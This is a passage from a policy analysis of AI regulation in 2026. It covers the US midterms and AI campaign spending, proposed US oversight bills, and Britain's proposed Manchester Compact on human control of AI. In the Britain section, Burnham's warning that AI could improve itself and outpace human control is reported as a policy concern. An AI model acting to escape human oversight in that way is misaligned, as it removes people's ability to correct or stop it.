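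Hashim and colleagues add that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The administration already asks to see new models first, as it showed in September when it held up British testers' access. The word "voluntary" may therefore understate Washington's influence over releases.

### How much AI mattered in the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, and analysts disagree about how much AI affected the result. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argues that AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) collects evidence that it mattered more. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures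 on data centres.

Campaign money supports the same conclusion, with some complications. Gage counts $44.4 million from groups that favour AI safety or oppose the industry on populist grounds, and $27.9 million from the industry's side. Two of the populist groups targeted eleven candidates, all of whom lost. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs, campaign groups that can raise unlimited sums, also lost. Public First, which campaigns for AI safety, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

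Hashim's caution seems right about the national result. Republicans lost seats in many places, so a Republican with industry money would often have lost even without it. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, and a voter worried about a data centre being built nearby may have no opinion on testing models for weapons skills. A voter can also call an issue important without changing parties over it. Comparing similar candidates of the same party who took different positions on AI would be a better test than counting wins.

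The election may change AI law even if AI did not influence the result. Hashim expects a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models to pass in the first few months of 2027. If Democrats ended up with 56 Senate seats, as seemed possible the day after the vote, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required for most legislation. Trump would also have to sign the bill, and Hashim thinks this is more likely after the defeat but not guaranteed.

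Earlier elections have not consistently predicted changes in domestic rules. Trump's victory in 2024 led to the repeal of Biden's order, the sharpest change in national rules in any of the countries compared here. Labour won in Britain the same year but passed no frontier law, despite promising one. A president can revoke an order alone, but a new frontier law takes months of work by legislators and ministers who have other priorities. The 2026 midterms could change rules only through legislation, and the new Congress does not sit until January 2027.

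### Britain and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November Andy Burnham, Keir Starmer's successor as prime minister, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He warned that AI could soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact".

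The proposed compact has four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open with governments and the public about risks and "quick to report incidents". Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

Incident reporting thus became a main aim of a proposed international compact, after scoring no higher than one in any of five summit declarations. The compact has no score yet because its text has not been agreed. Its stated aims mostly concern what developers should do, but a high score would require governments to make commitments themselves, such as passing serious reports to each other by a deadline. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, which will publish details of new international standards before the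 next G20 meeting in Miami.

The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AI had apparently assisted an attack on the work and pensions ministry the week before the announcement. The institute had also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

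But the attack did not create the plan, because on 22 September Burnham was already seeking a global agreement through the G20, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). The July break-in, the change of prime minister or the approaching G20 presidency could have influenced him, but the public record does not show which did.

British ministers will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Starmer's government seems to have feared that AI companies would move elsewhere to avoid British rules, and a common standard would reduce that risk. Waiting for one also lets ministers postpone a difficult bill, and there is reason to doubt the bill will follow because Labour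 has already promised a law without introducing one.

Other British measures are more concrete but cover AI developers only indirectly. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require organisations such as health, energy and water services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would extend cyber rules to data centres. The government included cybersecurity legislation in its programme in May, before the break-in. The Budget added £500 million for a package that includes testing frontier models, cyber defences and protection for schools and hospitals, so the share for testing is unclear. A new Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, is meant "to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely".

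### Events and frames as predictors

The table separates measures that had started before the break-in from those that appeared afterwards.

| Measure | Under way before July 2026? | Force on AI developers by early December |
|---|---|---|
| US tests of hacking ability | Yes, ordered on 2 June | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, from a draft of 4 June | None unless it passes |
| White House accord and audit deadlines | No sign of them | Voluntary |
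| US incident-reporting system | No sign of it | Official demands, but no new law |
| MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | No sign of them | None unless they pass |
| British cyberattack reporting | Yes, in the May programme | None aimed at AI models |
| Manchester Compact | First reported in September | None |

How well events predict policy depends on what counts as a change. Someone who expected the July break-in to produce binding national duties on developers within five months would have been wrong about both countries. A forecast based on the innovation-framed texts would have been right, but so would one that assumed no change. If voluntary audits and reporting systems count, events were the better predictor, because the New Delhi and Pax Silica texts contained little to suggest either.

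The comparison also lacks a control group, because every government learned of the break-in at about the same time. The year term λ in the regression proposed for a future study would therefore absorb the break-in's effect. Researchers could instead compare countries with different exposure to the attack, such as those where the affected companies operate and those where they don't.

The displacement view fits the domestic evidence worst, because innovation language continued alongside the new safety measures. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the June order, which created the hacking tests, as advancing American AI innovation. Obernolte promoted a bill with independent audits and incident reporting as a way to regulate "without undermining American innovation", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill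 to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Burnham's announcement in Britain was about safety and mentioned jobs and growth only briefly, yet he too asked companies to cooperate voluntarily. This is a counterexample to a reply that a defender of displacement could make, that the innovation frame kept these measures weak even if it did not prevent them.

The interests view explains that similarity well, because both governments wanted AI investment and had avoided binding duties before July, and both still avoided them in December. It explains less well the American demand for incident reports, which went beyond anything in the June order. Its supporters can say that the break-in changed what the government wanted, but they could say the same after any change of policy. The view yields a prediction only if someone records a government's interests before the event, and the strongest prediction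 it could have supported here was that new duties would remain voluntary.

The continuity view is right about testing, since work on hacking ability began before the break-in and continued through it under the heading of security. Incident reporting fits less well, because US officials had no public programme of it for AI developers, even under another name, until after companies had disclosed a series of failures.
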